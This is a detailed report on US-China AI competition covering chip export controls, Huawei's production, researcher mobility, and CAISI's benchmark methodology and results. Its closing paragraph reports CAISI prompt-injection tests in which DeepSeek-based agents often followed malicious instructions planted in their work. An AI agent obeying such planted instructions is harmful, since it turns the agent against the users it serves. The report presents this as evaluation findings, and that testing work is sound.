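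The count of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would cost $18 billion, while the $2.4 billion in sales would cover only about 80,000. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales, or the count is too high. An analyst should leave the 600,000 out of China's stock until there is better evidence. The 80,000 would add about a sixth to the legal imports in ChinaTalk's ledger.

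### Chinese companies outside China

BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 on Chinese-owned companies abroad clarified a requirement in place since 2023, according to a BIS spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026). The official record supports this account and explains why many news stories described the guidance as extending the controls to those companies. The requirement first took effect in November 2023. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS moved the part covering the most powerful chips to a different section of the regulations in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

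Tom's Hardware (2026) reports a claim that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips during this period. If the claim is true, those chips would probably make up a good part of the roughly one million H100e that Chinese labs are thought to use abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did not require data centres to give up chips they already had. In June it confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covers equipment containing the chips.

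The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese lab could therefore legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company with headquarters in China. Data-centre operators also need a licence if they start providing such a company with that much computing power later. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those behind shopping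 sites and social media feeds. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or a linked group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. ByteDance's deal for more than 2,000 B200s in Norway is about six times the limit.

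At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need about four months to repeat V3's training run and more than a year for a run the size estimated for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The limit therefore allows small models and experiments, but if a lab wants to train a frontier model on rented chips, its supplier will need a licence.

ByteDance and Alibaba both run large recommender systems, so the exemption helps them more than it helps DeepSeek or Moonshot. It also makes enforcement harder, because outsiders can't tell from a building or its power use whether the chips inside are used to recommend videos or train a model.

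| Transaction | Rule in December 2026 | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| H200-class chips to buyers in China | Licence, case by case | Nvidia has stopped shipping; Beijing limits imports |
| B200s and other faster chips to China | Licence, with refusal presumed | In effect a ban |
| Advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad | Licence, with refusal presumed | BIS restated the requirement in May 2026 |
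| Chips for large rentals abroad to Chinese-owned companies | Licence, case by case | Data centres already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence |
| HBM sold separately to China | Licence, with few exceptions | Chinese chipmakers rely on stockpiles and domestic supply |

### Huawei, SMIC and the shortage of memory

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, China's main substitute for Nvidia's. SMIC, a partly state-owned company in Shanghai, manufactures most of them, though TSMC made many of the earlier dies. Individual Chinese chips lag behind their Western counterparts by less than China's chip industry as a whole does. In July 2025 Epoch AI put the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's B200 at three times that of Huawei's 910C, down from a tenfold or greater gap between Western and Chinese chips in 2018.

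Huawei has more trouble connecting its chips. Nvidia's links carried more than ten times as much data as the standard connection on the 910C. Huawei's own linking system, which joins 384 chips, narrowed the gap but still had less than half of Nvidia's bandwidth.

SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never been allowed to sell them to China. SMIC therefore uses older machines and repeats some steps several times, which is slower and introduces more defects. According to reports in mid-2025, fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with about 90% for TSMC's comparable process. Even at 50%, SMIC needs 1.8 wafers to get as many working chips as TSMC gets from one. State support helps cover the extra cost, but the extra wafers still take up scarce factory time.

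HBM is probably an even tighter constraint. Huawei has had both SMIC's output and a stock of roughly 3 million TSMC dies for its processors, but for memory it has had only what it stockpiled before the December 2024 rule and what Chinese companies can make. The foreign companies SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the world's HBM, and the main Chinese contender, CXMT, started years after them. Making HBM means stacking thin memory chips and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires, and one bad layer can ruin the stack.

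The design of Huawei's chips makes the shortage worse. A 910C has about three quarters of an H100's arithmetic speed but carries 128 gigabytes of HBM, in eight stacks, compared with the H100's 80 gigabytes. Huawei therefore needs about twice as much memory to match the speed of one H100. Turning 3 million dies into 910Cs would take 12 million stacks of HBM.

Huawei responded in September 2025 by announcing a series of chips with HBM of its own design. The first, the Ascend 950PR, was to read memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, half as fast as the 910C. Huawei presented it as a cheaper chip for work that needs less bandwidth. That is a real use, but a company with plenty of good memory would have less reason to build such a chip. A faster version, at 4 terabytes per second, was due at the end of 2026.

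In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei was making less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia. If Nvidia's average chip is three times as fast as Huawei's, Huawei makes about an eighth as many chips at 4%. The estimate depends on how many dies work, how much memory Huawei can get and which chips each company is selling that year. It also depends on whether dies from TSMC count as Huawei's production, since that stock will run out.

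Forecasts of Huawei's output have been too low before. The company was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 Ascend 910B and 910C chips in 2025, but Cottier and Bye estimate that it had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described China as "right behind us". He was lobbying for permission to sell there at the time, and the remark is hard to reconcile with any published production estimate. Even if Huawei's output were double Epoch AI's figure, it would be less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

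### Enforcement

The controls restrict Chinese labs only as far as BIS and prosecutors can enforce them. The biggest criminal case, against employees of the server maker Supermicro, accounts for about half of the computing power in all the diversion cases that Epoch AI has collected. The quantities in an indictment are unproven, but they deserve more trust than press estimates because prosecutors usually have invoices and messages that outside researchers never see. In 2025 the United States was also investigating the chip manufacturer TSMC over the dies that ended up in Huawei's chips, with a possible fine of more than $1 billion.

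Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged it. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also asked about sales to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Megaspeed's missing chips make up much of the rest of Epoch AI's count. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

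The testimony confirms that smuggling happens, which few analysts doubted, but does not establish how much. More may come out soon. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December, and that senators discussed calling Nvidia's board members.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the controversy. The rule had long been expected, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work on it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). That is unusual for an export rule, and it followed months in which Kessler had reportedly pushed staff to approve sales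 faster.

### What the labs say about their chips

Several labs have said they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 暗涌Waves in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model's knowledge of the world was narrower than that of leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of the team's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on its next models.

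A lab has a motive to blame its chips for a disappointing model. Statements by listed companies are more convincing, because admitting a shortage can hurt the share price. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because of the supply of AI chips.

Z.ai limited daily sales of its coding subscription in January 2026 because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. American labs have also restricted heavy users, so such limits are evidence that a lab has too few chips to meet demand, but not that export controls caused the shortage.

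In a well-known August 2025 report, the *Financial Times* said that R1's successor was delayed after DeepSeek tried to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, at the authorities' encouragement, and ran into persistent technical problems. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The company never confirmed this. If the report is right, Beijing's wish to promote domestic chips partly caused the delay.

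The same split was common at other labs. Epoch AI found in 2025 that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 had used Western hardware for training. It also found that ByteDance and Tencent planned to train on Nvidia chips and run their models on Huawei's. Inference is easier to move to Huawei chips because it needs fewer chips working together. A crash during training can stop thousands of chips, while a server crash during inference makes some users wait. Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help move their software to its chips.

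Domestic chips have since become more common in training, including at Z.ai, MiniMax and Meituan. Only Meituan has made a statement that rules out Nvidia chips for a whole model, LongCat-2.0, and that model is months behind the frontier. MiniMax claims to have made "full use" of Chinese chips, but it could still have done most of the training on Nvidia chips.

### Do the controls slow the labs or help them?

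Supporters of the controls argue that a lab with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer customers. The labs' complaints support this, as does their interest in Nvidia chips whenever both governments allow them. Large internet companies applied for licences to buy H200s despite a 25% charge and conditions on their use, which they would not have done if Ascends were nearly as good.

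Critics reply that scarcity has made Chinese labs more efficient and given Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. They point to V3, which DeepSeek trained with unusually little computing power. In late 2026 they can also cite K3.1 Pro, which matched a score the best closed model had reached about two months earlier, although China has perhaps a seventh of the world's AI computing power.

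V3 is weaker evidence against the controls than it seemed in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which were as fast as H100s at most arithmetic and which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. The run mainly shows that the first version of the rules was too loose. Later rules also took time to have any effect, because labs kept using the chips they already owned.

Another weakness of the efficiency argument is that American labs also save computing power wherever they can, since a more efficient method lets them train a better model on the same chips. They can copy DeepSeek's published methods too. Chip scarcity probably led Chinese engineers to work on different problems, such as communication over slow links between chips, but it's less clear that scarcity made them more inventive overall.

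The argument about domestic chips is stronger. Huawei has clearly gained from Nvidia's lost sales, and Chinese labs now have a reason to put up with Huawei's software. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and it has restrained purchases of Nvidia's H20 and H200 even after Washington allowed them. Even if the United States lifted every restriction, Chinese labs might still not be able to buy freely. Beijing is therefore responsible for some of the shortage and some of Huawei's growth.

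The controls have probably slowed Chinese labs, more by limiting how many models they can train and how many customers they can serve than by keeping their best model far behind. Nobody has measured by how much, because nobody can observe how the labs would have done without the controls. They might have been level or ahead, so a short capability lag doesn't show that the effect is small.

An analyst could test whether scarcity makes labs more inventive by comparing how much training compute Chinese and American labs needed to reach the same score on a held-out benchmark in the same month. If it does, the Chinese labs should need less. The comparison would have to allow for distillation, and few labs now disclose enough to make the estimate. A frontier model trained entirely on SMIC-made processors with Chinese-made HBM would be decisive evidence that China can replace imported chips and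 memory. A model trained on Ascends with TSMC dies and Samsung memory would show only that Huawei can design a good chip.

The November rule may provide a more direct test. Data centres that already rent large numbers of chips to Chinese companies need a licence by 17 February 2027. If BIS refuses most of them and enforces the refusals, Chinese labs could within a few months lose much of the computing power they use abroad. If the labs that rent most then delay their flagship models, raise prices and tighten usage limits, while those with their own chips do not, that would be good evidence that the controls slow Chinese labs.

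## Where the researchers come from and whether they stay

Chinese labs hire mostly from Chinese universities. Some of their founders and research heads studied or worked in the United States first, but most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who were in America in 2019 are still there. The labs don't publish staff lists, so analysts look up the people named on technical papers, survey authors at large conferences and read job advertisements.

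### DeepSeek's authors

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly publications, for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. OpenAlex records the institution an author names on each paper, which gives a rough career history. They found one for 201 of the 223. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published their update, which added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

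| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

The share with only Chinese affiliations hardly changed, but the update has no affiliations for 85 authors. The share could be anywhere from 41%, if none of them had worked only in China, to 65%, if all of them had. It is probably above 54%, because the authors without affiliations in 2025 had published very little and were probably recent graduates.

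OpenAlex can also confuse people with the same name, and Chinese names often become identical when written in Latin letters. Two researchers called Yao Shunyu worked at leading American labs in 2025. One left OpenAI for Tencent and the other left Anthropic for Google DeepMind. Zegart and Johnston's list of the DeepSeek authors' American affiliations includes Pfizer, Amgen and Boston Children's Hospital, which appear to be other people's employers. Their study also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he isn't known to have worked there. Such errors credit researchers with foreign experience they don't have. Gaps in the records can also hide real foreign experience, since someone who studied abroad without publishing anything seems never to have left.

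The study's "Key Team" figures show how unstable the data is. The 2025 version counts 31 people who appear on all five DeepSeek papers, and the 2026 version counts 31 who appear on all seven. These should be the same people, since anyone on all seven papers is also on the first five. Yet the 2025 version lists 14 of them with only Chinese affiliations, and the 2026 version lists ten. A change in the database is a likelier explanation than four people taking posts abroad while still working on DeepSeek's papers.

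The Hoover Institution's update found that 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and concluded that American institutions train researchers who then leave. The sample can't support that conclusion because it contains only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so it omits almost all the Chinese researchers who stayed at Google or Stanford.

### Chinese researchers in America

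Measuring how many Chinese researchers stay in America requires starting with those already there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, used a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the sampling error is about seven percentage points either way, too small to change the finding that most stayed.

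The ten who went back have had a large influence for such a small group. Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot in 2023. Another also founded a company, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

All 100 were in the United States by 2019, so the study can't show whether younger researchers still want to go. Two earlier surveys of NeurIPS authors suggest that fewer do. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Even so, American institutions came to rely more on people educated in China, who made up 38% of their top researchers in 2022, up from 27% in 2019, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

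More recent counts cover papers rather than people. Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among authors at NeurIPS in 2025, ahead of Google. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong contributed to over half of the papers at another leading AI conference, and American institutions to about 32%. These figures can't be used to extend the earlier surveys, because a university with many students can produce many papers without employing many leading researchers.

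Conference counts have other weaknesses. They usually treat the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin, and some of the samples are small. MacroPolo (2019), the think tank that began these surveys, sampled 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames at the 2018 conference. The counts also omit a growing share of frontier work, because companies publish less of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that companies working alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022 but only six of the top 100 from 2024.

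Politics could also distort future counts. After a dispute involving NeurIPS in early 2026, a Chinese member of its organising committee called for a more equal system of academic evaluation, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). If Chinese researchers send their best papers elsewhere, China's share at NeurIPS will fall even if no one changes jobs.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) gives a widely quoted figure that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. The chart beside it shows net flows (arrivals minus departures), so more people leaving could explain part of the fall. The data also covers only talent outside China. It is good evidence that the United States attracts fewer researchers overall, but it can't show how many Chinese graduates now stay in China.

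### What job advertisements reveal

A lab that wants suitable applicants has to describe the work fairly accurately in its job postings. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), written for Epoch AI, uses these postings to study DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba.

In one job advertisement, ByteDance seeks an engineer to speed up inference with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which is strong evidence that it runs models on Nvidia chips. In another, it gives priority to applicants who know Huawei's or Cambricon's chips. Z.ai tells applicants that it trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Chinese chips. That model has 16 billion parameters, perhaps a tenth to a hundredth as many as the company's largest. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that labs often use Chinese chips for inference but rarely for the main training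 run of a large model. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is a claimed exception, but Meituan wasn't among the six companies.

The advertisements also show start-ups moving from renting computing power to owning it. DeepSeek sought staff for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and MiniMax and Moonshot were hiring people to help build their own. None mentioned computing power rented abroad, but this is weak evidence against such rentals because a lab can arrange them without advertising a job.

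DeepSeek and Moonshot advertised mainly for work on language models and products built on them. ByteDance and Alibaba were also hiring for robotics and wearable devices, and Alibaba for a voice assistant in cars. Z.ai advertised two robotics jobs, in a new unit for exploratory research. MiniMax advertised no jobs working on coding agents, yet by December its M4 led the Chinese models on the Intelligence Index, which relies heavily on agent tasks. Advertisements show where a lab is adding people, so they can leave out work that already has enough staff.

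On average, the Chinese labs asked for 1.6 years of experience and the American ones for 5.5. The gap is smaller without the advertisements that state no requirement, but the Chinese average is still only 3.4 years. Nearly 20% of the Chinese labs' open engineering posts were for students and new graduates.

Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's young authors were better established than the press assumed when it described the team as inexperienced. They even compare DeepSeek's authors favourably with those of OpenAI's o1. The comparison is less favourable than they suggest, since the median DeepSeek author had 249 citations and the median o1 author had 338, but 249 is still a respectable record.

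Only 47 of the 1,604 advertisements came from DeepSeek, so the averages are poor evidence about that lab. Advertisements also give no salaries for the most senior people, whom labs usually approach directly.

### Hiring between labs

Chinese companies have recruited several senior people from American labs. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025 to lead research at its Seed team. Tencent hired the Yao Shunyu who had worked at OpenAI and made him its chief AI scientist that December. American companies recruit Chinese researchers too. *The New York Times* reported that seven of the first 11 researchers Meta named to its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were born in China. Of Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 researchers, more than half of those employed by companies work for seven large American technology companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia.

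Competition inside China is probably a bigger threat to a lab such as DeepSeek. Luo Fuli, one of its 31 Key Team members, now leads the MiMo models at Xiaomi. DeepSeek's papers list people who have left, so a name on the latest paper doesn't show that the person still works there. Researchers also leave to start companies. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that Hu Han, formerly a core engineer on Tencent's models, was seeking money at a valuation of several hundred million dollars.

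DeepSeek has reportedly offered employees stock options to counter poaching, though nobody could say what the options were worth until its first outside funding round. Z.ai and MiniMax have been able to offer shares with a market price since they listed in January.

### Travel limits and the Manus case

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before travelling abroad. On 28 September it reported that some executives' spouses and children now also needed approval, even for short trips, and that officials planned to add more people to the list (summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026). The reports describe a permit system rather than a travel ban, and they rely on anonymous sources. No published list shows how many researchers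 the system covers.

Many accounts link the permits to a new exit and entry regulation, in force since 15 September. Article 4, as translated by the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism, lets ministries stop citizens who have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules from leaving the country if the violation may endanger industrial or technological security. Article 4's other exit bans last from six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit. Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that the ban requires a violation, and that a person's job or employer isn't enough. On their reading, Article 4 can't be the legal basis for requiring every leading researcher at DeepSeek to get approval to leave. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), considers the wording vague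 and expects its reach to become clear only when officials apply it.

The case of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, shows that Beijing will undo a foreign takeover to keep a company's technology and staff. Manus's Chinese founders had moved the business to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion in December 2025. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing had barred two of the founders from leaving China while it reviewed the deal. Beijing blocked the purchase in April and made Meta reverse it. By October Manus was independent again, had raised more than $500 million and was reopening its Beijing office, according to Peng.

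Manus built its product largely on other companies' models, so Meta would not have gained a frontier lab. The case matters more as a warning to founders that Beijing can still act against a company that has moved to Singapore. It may also encourage some founders to leave earlier. Bloomberg suggested that researchers with international ambitions might have to choose early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave.

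### Visas

In October 2025, China introduced the K visa for young foreign scientists and engineers, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. The visa would make little difference to the labs unless it changed whom they hire. In Zegart and Johnston's study, which predates the visa, only four of the 201 DeepSeek authors with known affiliations had never studied or worked in China.

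American policy affects far more of these researchers. Since 2018 Chinese students have faced long visa delays and proposals to ban them. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, for one year unless extended. The fee targeted people hired from abroad, and officials exempted graduates already in the country who changed from a student visa. It therefore did more to discourage labs from hiring someone in Beijing than from keeping a new Stanford graduate.

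In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) supports tighter controls in sensitive fields but argues that broad restrictions shrink American research and speed up China's drive for self-reliance. The surveys are consistent with this argument but don't prove it, because Chinese labs and universities improved quickly over the same years, which gave researchers a good reason to stay regardless of US policy.

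### Are people or chips the tighter constraint?

Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* argues that the competition is mainly about the conditions that produce talent, not about chips or subsidies. It describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China", which overstates the evidence, since about 30% of the authors covered in the Hoover Institution's update have some American affiliation. Zegart and Johnston argue more carefully that export controls can't make up for a shrinking American lead in talent.

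Lab leaders, including Liang, have mostly complained about a shortage of chips, and their hiring supports that complaint. If the labs were mainly short of capable engineers, they probably could not fill so many posts with new graduates.

The shortage of chips therefore probably limits Chinese labs as a group more than the shortage of people does. The people in short supply are mostly researchers who have already led a large training run. That explains why companies poach them and why the Chinese government wants to approve their holiday travel. Limited computing power makes this shortage worse, because few people can learn to manage a run on tens of thousands of chips unless their employer has that many.

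## Testing how far Chinese models are behind

A lab's money, chips and staff don't show how good its models are, so two government bodies test the models. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the best Chinese open-weight model performed as well as an American model released six months earlier. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills.

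### How CAISI runs a test

CAISI starts by downloading the model's weights. When it assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it took them from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the test questions and couldn't change the model during the test. CAISI can't download the weights of closed models, so it sends its questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. It would have to do the same with a Chinese lab that keeps its weights private, as ByteDance mostly does.

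A badly configured model can score far below its real ability, so CAISI also checks its own set-up. It uses the settings that the developer recommends, then repeats a test for which the developer has published a score. For DeepSeek V4 Pro this was GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GLM-5.2 CAISI also repeated a mathematics competition, partly because it was running a compressed version of the model that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. Z.ai seems to serve the same version to its own users. CAISI reproduced the developers' scores for both models. Without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, GLM-5.2's scores on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower.

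CAISI then runs its benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Most are public, so a lab may have trained its model on the questions, deliberately or not. CAISI therefore adds held-out benchmarks, whose questions the tester keeps private. Two of the nine benchmarks in the V4 Pro evaluation were held out. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote, a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and its score depends on how many hidden checks the new version passes. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. A few outside companies may have seen the puzzles in that part. CAISI committed to the whole suite in advance, so it could not pick only the tests on which V4 did badly.

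On agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps, CAISI gives every model the same supporting software and token budget, because a model allowed to work longer usually solves more. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it also tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. The results therefore compare what the models can do, and the public versions of the American models will sometimes do less.

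### Turning the results into one score

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI uses a method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. The AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model i has a capability θi and each task j has a difficulty δj. The probability that the model solves the task is:

p = σ(θi − δj), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

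The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's capability θi equals the task's difficulty δj, the model solves the task half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θi − δj). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer adjusts all their values together until the predicted probabilities fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A task that only the strongest models solve ends up with a high δ. CAISI gives each subject area equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its area. Otherwise the 489 software problems in one benchmark would count for far more than the 30 mathematics problems in another.

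CAISI rates models' capability on a scale where, as in chess ratings, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. In its May 2026 report on V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored the model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time.

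On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. On an easy task that V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time. The gap between two strong models therefore looks much smaller on easy benchmarks. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

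The method works even when a model has not taken every test. V4 attempted only some of the 285 hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond, so CAISI used the fitted statistical model to estimate V4's score on the whole set. A small share of a benchmark's questions can be enough. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites work by Kipnis and colleagues that reduced six benchmarks with 28,632 questions to less than 3% of those questions. In a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that explicit statistical models of this kind make benchmarking more accurate and reliable than averages alone.

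The cost of a single score is that it covers up how uneven the gap is. These are the results behind V4's 800 points, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, held-out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
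| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests, average | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 was far behind on the first three and close on the rest, and it beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on FrontierScience. On the software benchmarks, it trailed GPT-5.5 by seven percentage points on the public one and by 34 on the private one, PortBench. The scores alone don't show whether V4 had trained on problems like the public ones or PortBench is harder and so better at separating strong models. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so prior exposure to the questions can't be the whole explanation.

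### From a score to a number of months

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. In CAISI's tests it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, so its capability lag was eight months. CAISI also fits a straight line through each country's record-setting models and measures how far apart the lines are in time. This method also gave a lag of roughly eight months, and it depends less on how closely one pair of models happens to match.

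The 28-point margin of error on V4's score changes its estimated lag by a little under a month either way. This assumes that GPT-5 scored about 800, which would mean the American frontier rose about 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6, or about 33 a month.

The choice of benchmarks matters much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it lagged by eight months.

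A lag also doesn't predict how long the next step will take. The American frontier gained at least 260 more points between Opus 4.6 in February and GPT-5.5 in April. American labs took eight months to get from V4's level to GPT-5.5's, but Chinese labs could take more or less time.

### CAISI's evaluations since 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI's first such evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports the largest gaps in software and cyber tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of these tasks than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1.

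The announcement also quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, as saying that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". The department wants American models to win, which is a reason to read its summaries with some care. The tables are more useful because they include scores on public benchmarks, which other testers can try to reproduce.

In December 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had been the most capable Chinese model when it was released, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored below GPT-5 on seven of eight benchmarks and slightly above it on the other, a mathematics contest. The gap was widest on Cybench, another set of hacking puzzles, where K2 Thinking solved 40% and GPT-5 73.5%. CAISI didn't give the gap in months, but GPT-5 came out three months before K2 Thinking, so the overall lag was probably more than three months.

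CAISI then tested V4 Pro in May 2026 and found it eight months behind. In July it found GLM-5.2 six months behind, because the model was level with GPT-5.2. In cyber skills alone, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which was released in February, so it was only four months behind.

The fall from eight months to six is weak evidence that the gap was closing. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other on all seven software, science and mathematics benchmarks given to both. GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower on PortBench. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 was far behind, from the suite and added ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark for which it reported no V4 score. V4 itself might have matched a later model than GPT-5 on the new suite.

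CAISI also tests security and censorship but leaves the results out of the capability score. In 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. GLM-5.2 did much better on a similar test, where none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

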